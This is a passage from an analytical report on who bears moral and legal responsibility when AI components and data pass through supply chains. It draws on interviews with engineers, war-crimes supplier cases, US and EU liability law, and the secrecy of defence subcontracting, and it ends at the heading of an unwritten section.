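Few of the AI engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed denied that AI could do harm, but they usually thought preventing it was somebody else's job. One engineer left final responsibility for machine translation to the client. A researcher working on an optimisation method saw only the "general" ways people can abuse machine learning. Another participant had no time for such questions because nobody at the top had asked for them to be considered.

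Responsibility does not simply increase towards the user, since people near the end of the chain may not accept it. The technical lead at the virtual-reality company welcomed the buffer between engineers and users, and spoke of being able to "turn a blind eye" to some social aspects of the work. Colleagues occasionally brought the lead into conversations with customers, but the company was changing its process to stop this. The lead knew that the clients were in defence, so the buffer hid the details of the use but not its general nature. Still, the lead welcomed this ignorance and could have ended it by attending a meeting, so it is a much weaker excuse than Ismail's ignorance at Appen.

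Other contributors wanted to know more about how their work was used. One engineer could not say whether the US Army was using the team's software and wished that somebody would tell them where it was used and "for what purpose". Another looked closely at a client's videos for an "object tracking" project and realised that the system would monitor garment workers, who were at their machines from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. She may have been the only person to watch the videos, so the rest of the company could have delivered the system without learning what it was for.

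Widder and Nafus take their remedy from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who calls it "located accountability". Nobody can see the whole chain, so people should answer for the relationships they have and share more information within them. Widder and Nafus describe three ways to do this, from mildest to most radical.

A company could keep the present division of labour and attach a document to each component, with every firm adding what it knows. This would be easy, but the document would travel downstream with the component, and knowledge of the end use has to travel upstream to the contributors.

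Companies could also strengthen the links between them through contracts and by having customers and suppliers question each other, so that information moves in both directions. Suppliers could make some misuse harder. For example, one team removed tools that made it easy to turn face-detection software into face-recognition software. But anyone determined enough could still train their own recognition software, and the people a system might harm would have no guaranteed say.

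The most radical option is to give up modular development and build each system with the people it will affect. In one project, researchers and community health workers created a patient intake form by meeting weekly for 19 months, then every other week for another six months. That might suit a clinic, but a company could hardly do it for a language model with millions of users.

### Four contributors and one system

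In a hypothetical case, a security service wants to know which officials are talking to journalists. An integrator builds a system that transcribes tapped phone calls and flags suspicious ones, and the service uses it to put people in prison. The system learned the local language from recordings that a data vendor had paid people to transcribe. The security service is the main wrongdoer, but four contributors helped it, knowingly or not.

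| Contributor | What they knew | What they could have found out | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | The language, the pay and the instructions | Almost nothing, because staff would not name the client | Their own transcripts |
| Project manager at the vendor | That the recordings sounded like tapped calls | Possibly the use, by asking the sales staff | Could object, leave or warn somebody, but not cancel the contract |
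| Vendor | The client's name and its specification | The intended use, by refusing to sell without an answer | Could decline the work, limit the use by contract or tell the workers |
| Integrator | Everything | Nothing more | Could refuse to build the system |

The transcriber is not to blame on any of these theories. They heard fragments, had no particular reason to suspect a crime and would have learned nothing by asking. Even a worker who wondered about the fragments might have had no other income. Thompson warns against taking "I had no choice" literally, since it usually means that all the choices were bad, but he also thinks we should ask which alternatives were realistic. A refugee with no other source of pay may have had no realistic alternative.

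The manager's case is harder because the manager suspects something. If the manager thinks "I ought to ask about this" and then doesn't, to avoid trouble, they meet even Rosen's demanding test for blame, because they have consciously done what they believed to be wrong. But if over the next week the manager decides that the recordings are probably for a translation service, the blame may disappear under Rosen's test, although the manager has learned nothing new. That result is hard to accept. The critics can say that the manager had the capacity to find out, or did not care enough to do so. If the manager does ask and gets no answer, they are no longer responsible for the failure to find out. They then have to decide whether to go on working with a suspicion that nobody will confirm or dispel.

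The vendor had the best chance to find out what it did not know, because the client needed its data. It also kept other people ignorant. In Smith's examples, the person whose "benighting act" causes the ignorance is the one who later acts in ignorance. In a supply chain these are often different people. If the vendor withholds the client's name from the transcriber, the vendor is to blame for the transcriber's ignorance.

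The vendor is also made up of many people. A salesperson may know the client and an engineer may know the recordings, while the rule that lets clients stay anonymous may have been made before either of them joined. In such cases, Thompson proposes looking at who had the knowledge and power to change a faulty arrangement but didn't. He would then make particular people answerable for the arrangement in future. They would need to be independent and know the organisation well, which is a difficult combination because the people who know it best are usually insiders.

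The integrator's only likely defence is that another firm would have built the system, and Thompson's argument refutes that defence. Individual engineers at the integrator may still have an excuse if their employer hid the use from them. The security service is as much to blame as it would be if it had built the system alone.

Most of these judgements would change if the vendor had made the recordings for a hospital's dictation software and resold them five years later. In that case, nobody could have discovered the security service's plans while the transcribers were working, and the manager would have had nothing to suspect. The vendor's responsibility would depend on the second sale and on whether it asked the new buyer anything.

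### Should everyone have to ask?

There are reasonable arguments for the engineers' habit of leaving responsibility to the client. The final user chooses whom to watch or arrest, and the user or the integrator usually knows the most about the use. The maker of a general-purpose component can't foresee every use. Concentrating responsibility at the end of the supply chain would also give an injured person one place to take a complaint, instead of a dozen firms blaming each other.

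The final user may be the wrongdoer, and a security service that jails journalists' sources will not hold itself to account. If upstream contributors have no responsibility for the use, they also have good reason not to learn about it, and then those who might have refused or raised the alarm will not do so. The interviews also suggest a practical problem. When everyone expects the next person to take responsibility, the integrator can do the same. Blame can also pass back up the chain. Nguyen and colleagues quote an engineer who compared AI developers to an aircraft maker blaming one of its suppliers.

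The opposite view, that each contributor has a duty to ask, would remove the reward for staying ignorant. But asking would be much riskier for the transcriber, whose platform may stop sending work, than for the vendor, whose client wants something from it. A contributor can also only ask those inside its accountability horizon, which is often just the next firm along, and that firm may not know the answer either.

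A universal duty to ask about the end use would give many data workers what Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility", meaning formal responsibility for something over which they have no real authority. A vendor could have each worker tick a box confirming that they had considered the end use, and later cite that confirmation to blame the worker.

Their framework also separates the many hands problem into four forms. Responsibility can be spread within one organisation, be spread across several, or keep shifting as models train other models or AI agents start further agents, and powerful firms can put themselves beyond the rules. A company can deal with the first form largely by deciding who is responsible for what. When several firms are involved, no single firm can assign responsibility for the whole chain, and when one firm dominates, a small supplier's question may have no effect.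 Nguyen and colleagues still think people can solve the many hands problem, if necessary by changing the arrangements. A vendor that says nobody could have been accountable for its data therefore helped to make the arrangement it is describing.

Neither view is right as it stands. The final user is usually the most to blame, but this does not reduce what others owe, because blame is not a fixed total to be divided among them. The duty to ask should be heavier for contributors who have a reason for suspicion, somebody to ask and the power to act on the reply. In the example, it is heaviest for the vendor, then the manager. The transcriber may only have to take notice of something obvious. Asking also achieves little unless somebody has a duty to answer, and clients may resist that duty for commercial reasons. One computer science professor told Nguyen and colleagues that a company's use of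 AI "would almost be a trade secret", because it reveals the company's target market.

Asking can also fail inside a contributor's own firm. Some of the 75 technologists in Widder (2024), *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, had taken ethical concerns to their employers, often without result. Whether a contributor who gets no answer should continue depends on what they would lose by refusing and what refusing might prevent. A transcriber who needs the money can reasonably carry on. The vendor has much less excuse, because it could have insisted on an answer before it sold the data.

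## When does the law hold a supplier liable for someone else's use?

A supplier that should have insisted on knowing the end use may deserve blame without being legally liable. Courts usually hold a supplier liable for what a customer did only if the supplier had a particular state of mind, which varies with the kind of case. For the gravest wrongs, the supplier normally must have known about the use, so a supplier that knows less is often less likely to be held liable.

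### From purpose to strict liability

The example is again the data vendor whose transcripts helped a security service tap phones and jail journalists' sources. The table lists the tests from hardest to easiest for a victim to meet.

| Test | What a victim or prosecutor must show | Result for a supplier kept in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The vendor wanted to help the service commit the wrong | Not liable |
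| Knowledge | The vendor knew that the service was committing it, or would | Not liable |
| Wilful blindness | The vendor thought this highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it | Not liable, unless it helped to keep itself in the dark |
| Recklessness | The vendor saw a serious risk of it and sold the data anyway | Not liable, unless it saw the risk |
| Negligence | A reasonable vendor would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions | Liable if it should have found out |
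| Strict liability | The data were defective and caused the harm | Liable for the defect, whatever it knew |

The difference between purpose and knowledge matters to businesses because most suppliers only want the sale. If a prosecutor must prove that the vendor wanted journalists' sources in prison, nearly every vendor will avoid conviction.

International law has not settled whether a supplier must act with the purpose of helping a crime or only know that it is helping. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Two US federal appeals courts adopted that test for human rights suits, while a third required only knowledge. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, chose the knowledge test because nearly all the war crimes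 tribunals since 1945 had used it. The court also pointed out that the treaty never defines "purpose". Under another provision of the treaty, a person intends a consequence if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. If "purpose" is read the same way, the two tests are almost the same.

Knowledge need not mean certainty, either. According to the Ninth Circuit, it is enough that a supplier is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that its acts will assist a crime, even if it does not know which crime. When abuses are common knowledge, a court may infer that the supplier knew of them too. (US export rules also define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability.)

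### The gas that killed lice

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The firm was the exclusive agent east of the Elbe, but the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to customers. One customer was the SS, which used the gas to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, gives the charge as supplying the gas to kill Allied nationals in the camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used".

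The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they could convict only if they were sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people. Carelessness about how the gas would be used would therefore not have been enough.

There was direct evidence against Tesch. A former bookkeeper testified to having read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders. According to the report, the leaders had complained that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and Tesch had proposed gassing people in the same way as vermin. A stenographer said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that Zyklon B was being used on human beings. Tesch denied both accounts.

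No conversation or document showed that Weinbacher knew the gas was being used to kill people. The prosecution asked the court to infer it from how the firm worked. Weinbacher ran the business while Tesch travelled, which was as many as 200 days a year. He had access to all the books and reports and earned a commission on profits. Auschwitz had been the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the orders would not have stood out. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

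The court gave no reasons, so we don't know whether it thought Weinbacher had read an incriminating report or worked out the truth from the sales figures. Either way, a court can find that a senior manager knew about a use even if no document or witness proves that knowledge.

The court acquitted Drosihn, who said he had heard about the gassings only after the war. But the judge advocate had also advised that Drosihn was not guilty, whatever he knew, if he could not have influenced or prevented the deliveries. The acquittal may therefore rest on his lack of power rather than his ignorance. Similarly, Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that nobody had prosecuted the clerks who said they had read Tesch's reports. This is some reassurance for an engineer who learns what a client is doing but has no say over the contract. It protects a data worker less clearly, because Drosihn had no part in supplying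 the gas, while a data worker makes part of what the vendor sells.

Tesch's lawyer had argued that selling a material with legitimate uses was no war crime, and the convictions imply that the court disagreed. Later tribunals have rejected that argument explicitly. The Ninth Circuit quotes the appeal judgment against Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president who supplied rebels in Sierra Leone. That judgment held that "perfectly innocuous items, such as satellite phones" can assist a crime, and that what matters is their actual effect.

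Not knowing about a customer's criminal use is a much stronger defence for a supplier than having sold a product that was harmless in itself. In the later trial of managers from the chemical company IG Farben, the tribunal acquitted defendants over sales of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew of its criminal use.

### The chemicals trader

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, delivered in twenty shipments from 1985 to early 1988. The chemical has peaceful uses in inks and dyeing but can be converted into mustard gas in one step. Other suppliers had pulled out under international pressure, so Iraq came to depend on him completely. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish population, killing thousands. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) quotes at length from the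 Dutch appeal judgment against him.

According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, the appeal court found that van Anraat knew his chemical went into mustard gas, that Iraq was fighting a long war, and that it had already used the gas. From this, the court concluded that he was well aware Iraq would use more of the gas in the ordinary course of events. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew of any planned attack or wanted one to happen, and the court assumed that he acted only for profit. His help did not have to be indispensable, as long as it made the crime easier.

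The same evidence did not prove complicity in genocide, which depends on an intention to destroy a group. According to the International Crimes Database, the trial court had acquitted him of that charge because nobody had proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. The appeal court considered a lower standard from Dutch law, which requires only that a person knowingly accept a reasonable chance of something, and found that the evidence did not meet that standard either.

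Van Anraat therefore knew enough about his customer to be guilty of one crime but not of another. A data vendor could be in the same position if it knows that its client is an army at war but not that the army is targeting civilians.

The appeal court raised van Anraat's sentence from 15 to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court later took off six months because the case had lasted so long. In explaining the sentence, the appeal court warned that traders in weapons or their raw materials who do not exercise "increased vigilance" could become involved in very serious crimes. But it convicted van Anraat for what he knew, not for failing to investigate his customers. A trader who sold the same chemical and honestly believed it was for textiles would probably not have been convicted.

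### Services open to everyone

In civil cases, victims often seek compensation from a company because the wrongdoer is out of reach. The US Anti-Terrorism Act lets Americans sue anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) notes that plaintiffs have used it to sue energy companies, media outlets, banks, pharmaceutical companies, contractors and internet businesses.

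*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The companies knew in general that this was happening. In its appeal to the Supreme Court, Twitter (2022) said it provided "generic, widely available services" and argued that it should not be liable merely because it could have done more to keep terrorists out.

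The Supreme Court agreed unanimously. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the participation must concern the particular attack. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that substantial help to an enterprise in general is not enough. The platforms had treated the Islamic State like any other user. Akerman, another law firm, observes that admitting users with hardly any screening and using algorithms to match content to them did not amount to knowing and substantial assistance.

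The Court also said that a plaintiff with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. This favours companies that sell the same thing to everybody. A cloud company with a million customers knows that some of them are probably criminals, but under *Taamneh* that general knowledge does not make it liable for each crime. If its engineers modify the service for one customer and learn what that customer is doing, the case against the company becomes much stronger.

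Without this rule, phone companies and email providers would be liable for every crime their customers planned, and would probably respond by monitoring everyone or refusing to serve people who looked risky. The drawback is that a company can remain ignorant of its customers by not screening them.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 2011, followers of Falun Gong and relatives of followers who had disappeared sued Cisco, a US maker of networking equipment. China had banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had helped China find and torture believers by designing and building the Golden Shield, a surveillance system, to order.

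According to the complaint, Chinese officials told bidders that they mainly wanted to know whether the technology could eliminate Falun Gong. A Cisco presentation allegedly listed *douzheng*, a term for violent persecution campaigns, among the project's key purposes. The complaint also alleges that engineers in California built tools that identified believers from their patterns of internet use, and kept upgrading the system for years. No court has tested these allegations, because the dispute was over whether the case could proceed if they were true.

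The Ninth Circuit decided in 2023 that Cisco could be liable for crimes that police committed with its tools. Cisco argued that the police could use the tools lawfully, but the court held that a product with several uses can still give substantial help to a crime. Cisco also argued that it could be liable only if its help was "specifically directed" towards the crimes. That test would protect most general-purpose suppliers, but the court rejected it because the tribunal that introduced it in 2013 had abandoned it within a year.

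On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision for reasons that had little to do with Cisco's conduct. The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law. *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new kinds of claim under that statute. The Court left in place only the assumption that people can sue over three wrongs familiar in the 18th century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Since this rules out suing for torture under the statute, it also rules out suing for aiding torture.

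One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. That law applies to anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, and eight of nine justices agreed that this does not include people who only assist.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests on the separation of powers. She argued that suits like this one require a US court to judge a foreign government, and that Congress is better placed to weigh the diplomatic consequences. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that Congress and the executive had both condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, and that China had not even filed an objection. The majority's argument would be more reassuring if Congress seemed likely to act, since the victims have no other recourse in federal court. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, published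 by the Council on Foreign Relations, says the decision "nullified any effective examination under federal law" of the claims.

The Supreme Court did not decide between purpose and knowledge, or say whether the law should treat suppliers of custom-built technology more strictly than suppliers of general-purpose technology. The distinction no longer matters in suits under the Alien Tort Statute, where a firm that wrote software to track down believers is now as safe as one that sold the police ordinary routers. It still matters under laws in which Congress has expressly prohibited aiding a wrong, such as the Anti-Terrorism Act, but that Act would not help a Chinese dissident tortured by the police.

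The ruling hurts victims more than the small number of judgments suggests, because it leaves companies little reason to settle. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that few plaintiffs had won at trial under the statute but many more had obtained large settlements, some worth millions of dollars. Companies are already using the ruling in other cases. Within weeks, CACI (2026), a military contractor sued by former Abu Ghraib prisoners, told an appeals court that the decision barred the claims against it. State law, criminal prosecution and foreign courts remain possible routes. Dutch courts, for example, convicted van Anraat even though he had supplied a foreign government.

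### Carelessness and faulty parts

Negligence is the first test on the scale under which a supplier who honestly did not know about the use can be liable. A court compares what the supplier did with what a reasonable supplier would have foreseen and done. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says that even a person who chooses to act through an agent or a machine is responsible only for failing to guard against foreseeable risks. It also cites the argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are not foreseeable unless people can see how the system reaches its decisions.

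Negligence law also generally doesn't hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong. There are exceptions, such as when a supplier hands a dangerous object to someone likely to misuse it. In the American Law Institute's summary of US law, that exception applies if the supplier "knows or has reason to know" of the danger. "Reason to know" means having facts from which a sensible person would conclude that the danger exists. It doesn't require the supplier to look for more facts, whereas "should know" does. A vendor that hears tapped calls in its recordings therefore has reason to know something, but it might not if it never listened to them.

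Strict product liability ignores the state of mind altogether, but it requires a defect. Under the usual US rule, the maker of a component is liable in two situations. Either the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or its maker substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective. Building a part to the buyer's specification is not enough for the second, and neither is technical advice alone. The reasoning is that a maker of sound parts should not have to check the designs of every company that buys them. (A firm that builds to the US government's specifications may have a further defence.)

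US courts have only begun to apply supplier liability to AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed against Google as well as Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. She argued, among other things, that Google was liable because it had supplied a component and helped integrate it into the chatbot. The parties settled before trial.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim against the manufacturers of both, provided that the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. A component can be intangible, or a service such as a continuous feed of traffic data. Whether a batch of training labels counts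 as a component is an open question.

Under the directive, a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. This protects a fine-tuning firm that followed an integrator's instructions. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Disclosure might show an injured person who supplied what, but only after the harm has occurred.

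All these rules apply to products that fail. If a power plant's cameras miss a fire because the image labels were wrong, the injured workers may have a claim against whoever supplied the labels. But nothing is defective when a police force's cameras correctly pick out a protester. The EU directive provides compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property and data, and under its preamble, a breach of privacy or an act of discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. A supplier who knew nothing about the end use can therefore be held strictly liable, but seldom for the uses that clients have most reason to hide.

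### When it is safer not to ask

If the vendor asks the security service about its plans and the answer is harmless, the vendor has a document showing that it acted in good faith. If the answer is "phone tapping", the vendor has to turn down the sale or go ahead with knowledge that a prosecutor could use. If it never asks, it keeps the sale and avoids that knowledge. Asking is therefore risky mainly for suppliers that expect a bad answer, who are also the ones that most need to ask.

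A company's own inquiries can be used against it in court. In the case against Cisco, the plaintiffs cited two kinds of evidence that the company knew about the persecution: reports from consultants it had hired to follow news about the Golden Shield, and shareholder resolutions calling for an internal investigation. The plaintiffs would have had less evidence if Cisco had not commissioned the reports. In *Taamneh*, the platforms' light screening of users did not count against them. These cases show that suppliers have an incentive not to investigate how their products are used, but not how many suppliers act on it.

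The doctrine of wilful blindness is supposed to remove the advantage of not asking. In the leading US case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without saying that the design was a copy. The lawyer found no problem. When the patent owner sued, the company said it had not known about the patent. The Supreme Court treated it as if it had known, because it had believed there was a high probability that the patent existed and had taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, including not telling its lawyer about the copying.

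A data vendor could meet both conditions. Suppose its transcribers report hearing tapped calls, the manager concludes they are probably right, and the sales director tells everyone to stop asking and deletes the client's name from the files. A court could then treat the vendor as knowing what it had avoided finding out.

Most of the ignorance in AI supply chains doesn't begin with suspicion, as wilful blindness does. Figure Eight let customers stay anonymous as a general practice, so it didn't need to suspect any of them. Microsoft promises all its customers that it won't read their files. That promise protects hospitals and banks as well as Unit 8200, and it would be hard to call it a step to avoid one particular fact. Both policies came before any suspicion. Once The Guardian had named the unit and the type of data, Microsoft could no longer rely on its policy in the same way.

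Large firms have another advantage when their knowledge is scattered among employees, none of whom knows enough to suspect a crime. US courts disagree about whether they may combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. In courts that don't allow this, a firm is better protected if its departments don't share information.

Wilful blindness also doesn't cover suppliers with moderate suspicions. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court distinguished it from recklessness, in which a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. If the claim requires knowledge, a vendor that thinks there is a one in three chance of phone tapping, does nothing to hide the evidence and doesn't ask would probably not be liable for the sale.

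## What does defence subcontracting show?

Defence contractors have worked in secrecy for far longer than AI firms, and the US government has had to decide what to tell each of them. During the Second World War, it told most of them almost nothing. It still conceals a great deal today, but a contractor that handles secrets usually knows that the work is for defence.

### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the US project to build an atomic bomb and, according to the Nuclear Museum, was the only person who knew about all of it. Workers learned only what their own jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The scientists rebelled. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, insisted on weekly talks where scientists there could share problems.

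Feynman, one of those scientists, described the effects of this secrecy in *Los Alamos From Below*, reminiscences published in 1976. He recalls that he himself had a choice. A colleague at Princeton told him the secret to recruit him. Feynman refused, went back to his thesis for about three minutes, and then changed his mind because he feared Germany would build the bomb first.

Senior staff at Oak Ridge, the plant that separated uranium for the atomic bomb, knew what they were separating but not how the bomb worked. Those below them did not know what they were doing. Staff kept making mistakes in measuring the uranium, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, although the Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's knowledge at Los Alamos. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said they would,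 he asked whether it would explode.

The Army had worked out that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold enough purified uranium at one time to make a bomb. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at sustaining a chain reaction. Feynman estimated that in water, a hundredth of that amount could release enough radiation to kill people nearby. Los Alamos sent him to inspect the plant, where he found other dangers, such as boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to hand over safety rules without explaining them. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain them. The colonel gave way, and Oak Ridge's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

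The staff at Oak Ridge did not know the relevant physics. In principle, someone could have taught them about slow neutrons without mentioning a bomb. But the policy that hid the bomb also kept the people who understood the danger away from the people exposed to it. The officers who decided what the staff needed to know did not understand the danger either, so they could not tell which facts were safe to withhold. A client who does not know what might go wrong in data work takes a similar risk by giving the workers only their instructions.

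The story comes only from one man's memory and portrays him very favourably ("I was a god coming down from the sky!"). His other well-known story is easier to check.

### The computing group

At Los Alamos, soldiers with engineering ability ran IBM punched-card machines that calculated how the bomb would behave. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Feynman says they had solved three problems in nine months when he took over. Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work. The soldiers became enthusiastic, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. They solved nine problems in the next three months, which Feynman calls "nearly ten times as fast" (nine times, by his figures).

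*The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that the group went from less than one simulation a month to 12 between April and July 1945, or three a month. Both accounts give that later rate, but they may differ on the earlier one. If the earlier rate was just under one a month, the group became only a little more than three times as fast. Archer relies partly on published reminiscences of Los Alamos, so the paper is not a fully independent check.

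Other things had changed as well. Feynman had replaced a supervisor whose fascination with the machines led him to neglect the group. Special IBM multipliers had come into use in November 1944, some months before the soldiers learned the purpose of their work, probably in March 1945 according to Archer. Much of the gain came from running up to three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each, a change Feynman also mentions. On Archer's figures, that change alone could explain most of the improvement.

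Still, the soldiers may have thought of such improvements because they understood the work. Feynman describes one that they clearly devised themselves. A mistake in a deck of 50 cards spread only to neighbouring cards in each cycle, so the soldiers took about ten cards around it, ran them through quickly to get the right numbers, and merged these into the main deck. Someone who knew only which holes to punch would have been unlikely to think of this.

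The story is not evidence against dividing work into small pieces, because a manager can do that and still explain what the work is for. Before the machines arrived, the laboratory tested the program with a room of women using hand calculators. Each did a single operation, such as cubing a number, and passed the card on. This was much faster than having each person do every step.

The story also cannot show what happens when contributors dislike the purpose. The soldiers were delighted to help win the war, much as Chandler and Kapelner's workers were more willing to label images for cancer research. The soldiers were also under military orders and could not have quit.

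### How secret work passes from firm to firm today

In the modern US system, a company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work, and a government agency or a contractor that wants to hire the company has to sponsor it. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets out three conditions that each employee must then meet. The government must find the person eligible, the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they must have a "need-to-know", which means that somebody who already holds the information has decided that the person requires it for their part of a contract. Even an engineer with the highest clearance therefore has no right to see another project's classified information without a need-to-know.

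A contract counts as classified if the work requires access to secret information, even when nothing in the contract itself is secret. According to the U.S. Army's *FAR Clause*, a guide to the procurement rules, every such contract must include a clause that binds the contractor to the security manual. The agency also attaches DD Form 254, whose 18 items include the clearance the firm needs, the places where it may do the work, the kinds of secrets it will see and the office that will inspect it.

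Item 9, the most relevant to end use, requires the agency to describe the purchase in unclassified words, with enough detail for "an adequate picture of the project". The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018) allow an agency to move the description to a secret attachment only in rare cases, when no unclassified description is possible, and the contractor still receives that description. But "adequate" is vague. The examples in the instructions are words such as "research", "production" and "services", so an official could write a true description that conveys very little.

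The main (prime) contractor often hires subcontractors. Before sharing any secrets with one, it must decide that the subcontractor needs them for a legitimate government purpose. It must then repeat the security clause in the subcontract (a flow-down clause) and fill in a new DD Form 254. It may copy across only the guidance relevant to the subcontractor's part. Each subcontractor that hires another firm fills in another form.

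Each firm may therefore learn less than the one that hired it, but every form normally includes the number of the original prime contract. US contract numbers begin with a code for the office that issued them, so even a firm three contracts away can usually tell which part of the government is paying. An investigator can trace the number too, but reporters had no such number to connect the Toloka tasks with Moscow's cameras.

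Suppose the US Air Force orders software that finds missile launchers in secret satellite images.

| Firm | What it learns | What it may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor, which builds the system | The customer, the full specification and the rules on what is secret | Where and when the Air Force will use the system |
| First subcontractor, which fine-tunes the model | The prime contract number, a description of its task and the images it needs | How the rest of the system works |
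| Second subcontractor, which labels the images with cleared staff | The prime contract number, what to mark and that the images are secret | What the system does once it finds a launcher |
| Maker of the labelling software, with no clearance | The name of the firm that bought a licence | That the software has a military use at all |

These are the firms' views. A labeller at the second subcontractor might see only the images and instructions, though they would know from the clearance process that the work involved government secrets.

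Special access programmes add further security for especially sensitive secrets. The agency can impose extra rules and must approve any subcontracting. It can also obtain a "carve-out", which transfers oversight of the contract from the Pentagon's usual security inspectors to the programme's own security office, though the usual inspectors still oversee the firm's basic clearance. The most secret work can therefore have the least outside oversight, even though its contributors might most want an outsider to turn to.

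### What the crowd worker lacks

A cleared subcontractor usually knows that the work is for defence and has agreed to do it. It also has an official to complain to. The crowd workers who labelled images for Project Maven did not know the work was for defence, had not agreed to do defence work, and had no such official.

Knowing that the work is for defence lets someone who objects to all military work stay away, but it does not help someone who would label images for a rescue system and not for a targeting system. Many AI professionals in CSET's surveys made such distinctions. An employee may also agree to defence work in general and learn much later what a particular project does, when leaving would mean giving up a career that depends on a clearance.

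The inspectors check that the firm protects its secrets, so they would offer little help to an engineer with doubts about a weapon. Complaints about wrongdoing go elsewhere, mainly to the Pentagon's inspector general.

Even so, the system weakens one argument for not telling contributors the end use of their work. If the Pentagon can write an unclassified description of almost every secret contract, a client with an ordinary commercial secret can probably describe its project in a sentence. Military work is harder for a crowdwork platform, which can't vet its workers as the Pentagon does.

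### Makers of ordinary parts

Defence subcontracting differs less from crowd work when the subcontract requires no access to classified information. Under the Department of Defense's manual, such a subcontract is not a classified contract, even if it contributes to a secret weapon, so the supplier needs no clearance and receives no DD Form 254.

IBM was in roughly this position in 1944, when it supplied punched-card machines for Los Alamos without being allowed to know where they were going. Nicholas Lewis's *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) recounts that secrecy prevented the company from sending a crew to install them. The Army found an IBM technician it had already drafted, but the machines arrived three days before he did, so Feynman and two colleagues assembled them from the blueprints. IBM did know something about the work. It later built special multipliers at the laboratory's request,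 and in 1945 it set up a computing centre in New York to help with the calculations. Archer reports that Feynman went there to show the staff how to wire the machines. IBM began as a supplier of standard equipment and became more involved as its customer needed more from it, as Microsoft's engineers did when they secured a system for Unit 8200.

Some makers of ordinary parts learn that an order is military. The US government can give defence orders a priority rating, which puts them ahead of a supplier's other work. These orders must include a statement that they are for national defence, and suppliers pass the rating on when they buy materials to fill them. A factory that makes bolts for a drone may therefore know more about the end use than a person who labels the drone's images.

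The Maven images were evidently not classified, or Google could not have sent them to anonymous workers. The material Appen's transcribers handled for the US military was presumably unclassified too. Once an agency removes the classified information from a task, it can give the task to anybody and no longer has to describe the project on a DD Form 254. The US government designed these forms to protect information, and contributors learn a project's purpose from them only as a side effect. Most people who build AI systems handle no classified information, so this precedent covers few of them as it stands.

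### Reporting wrongdoing

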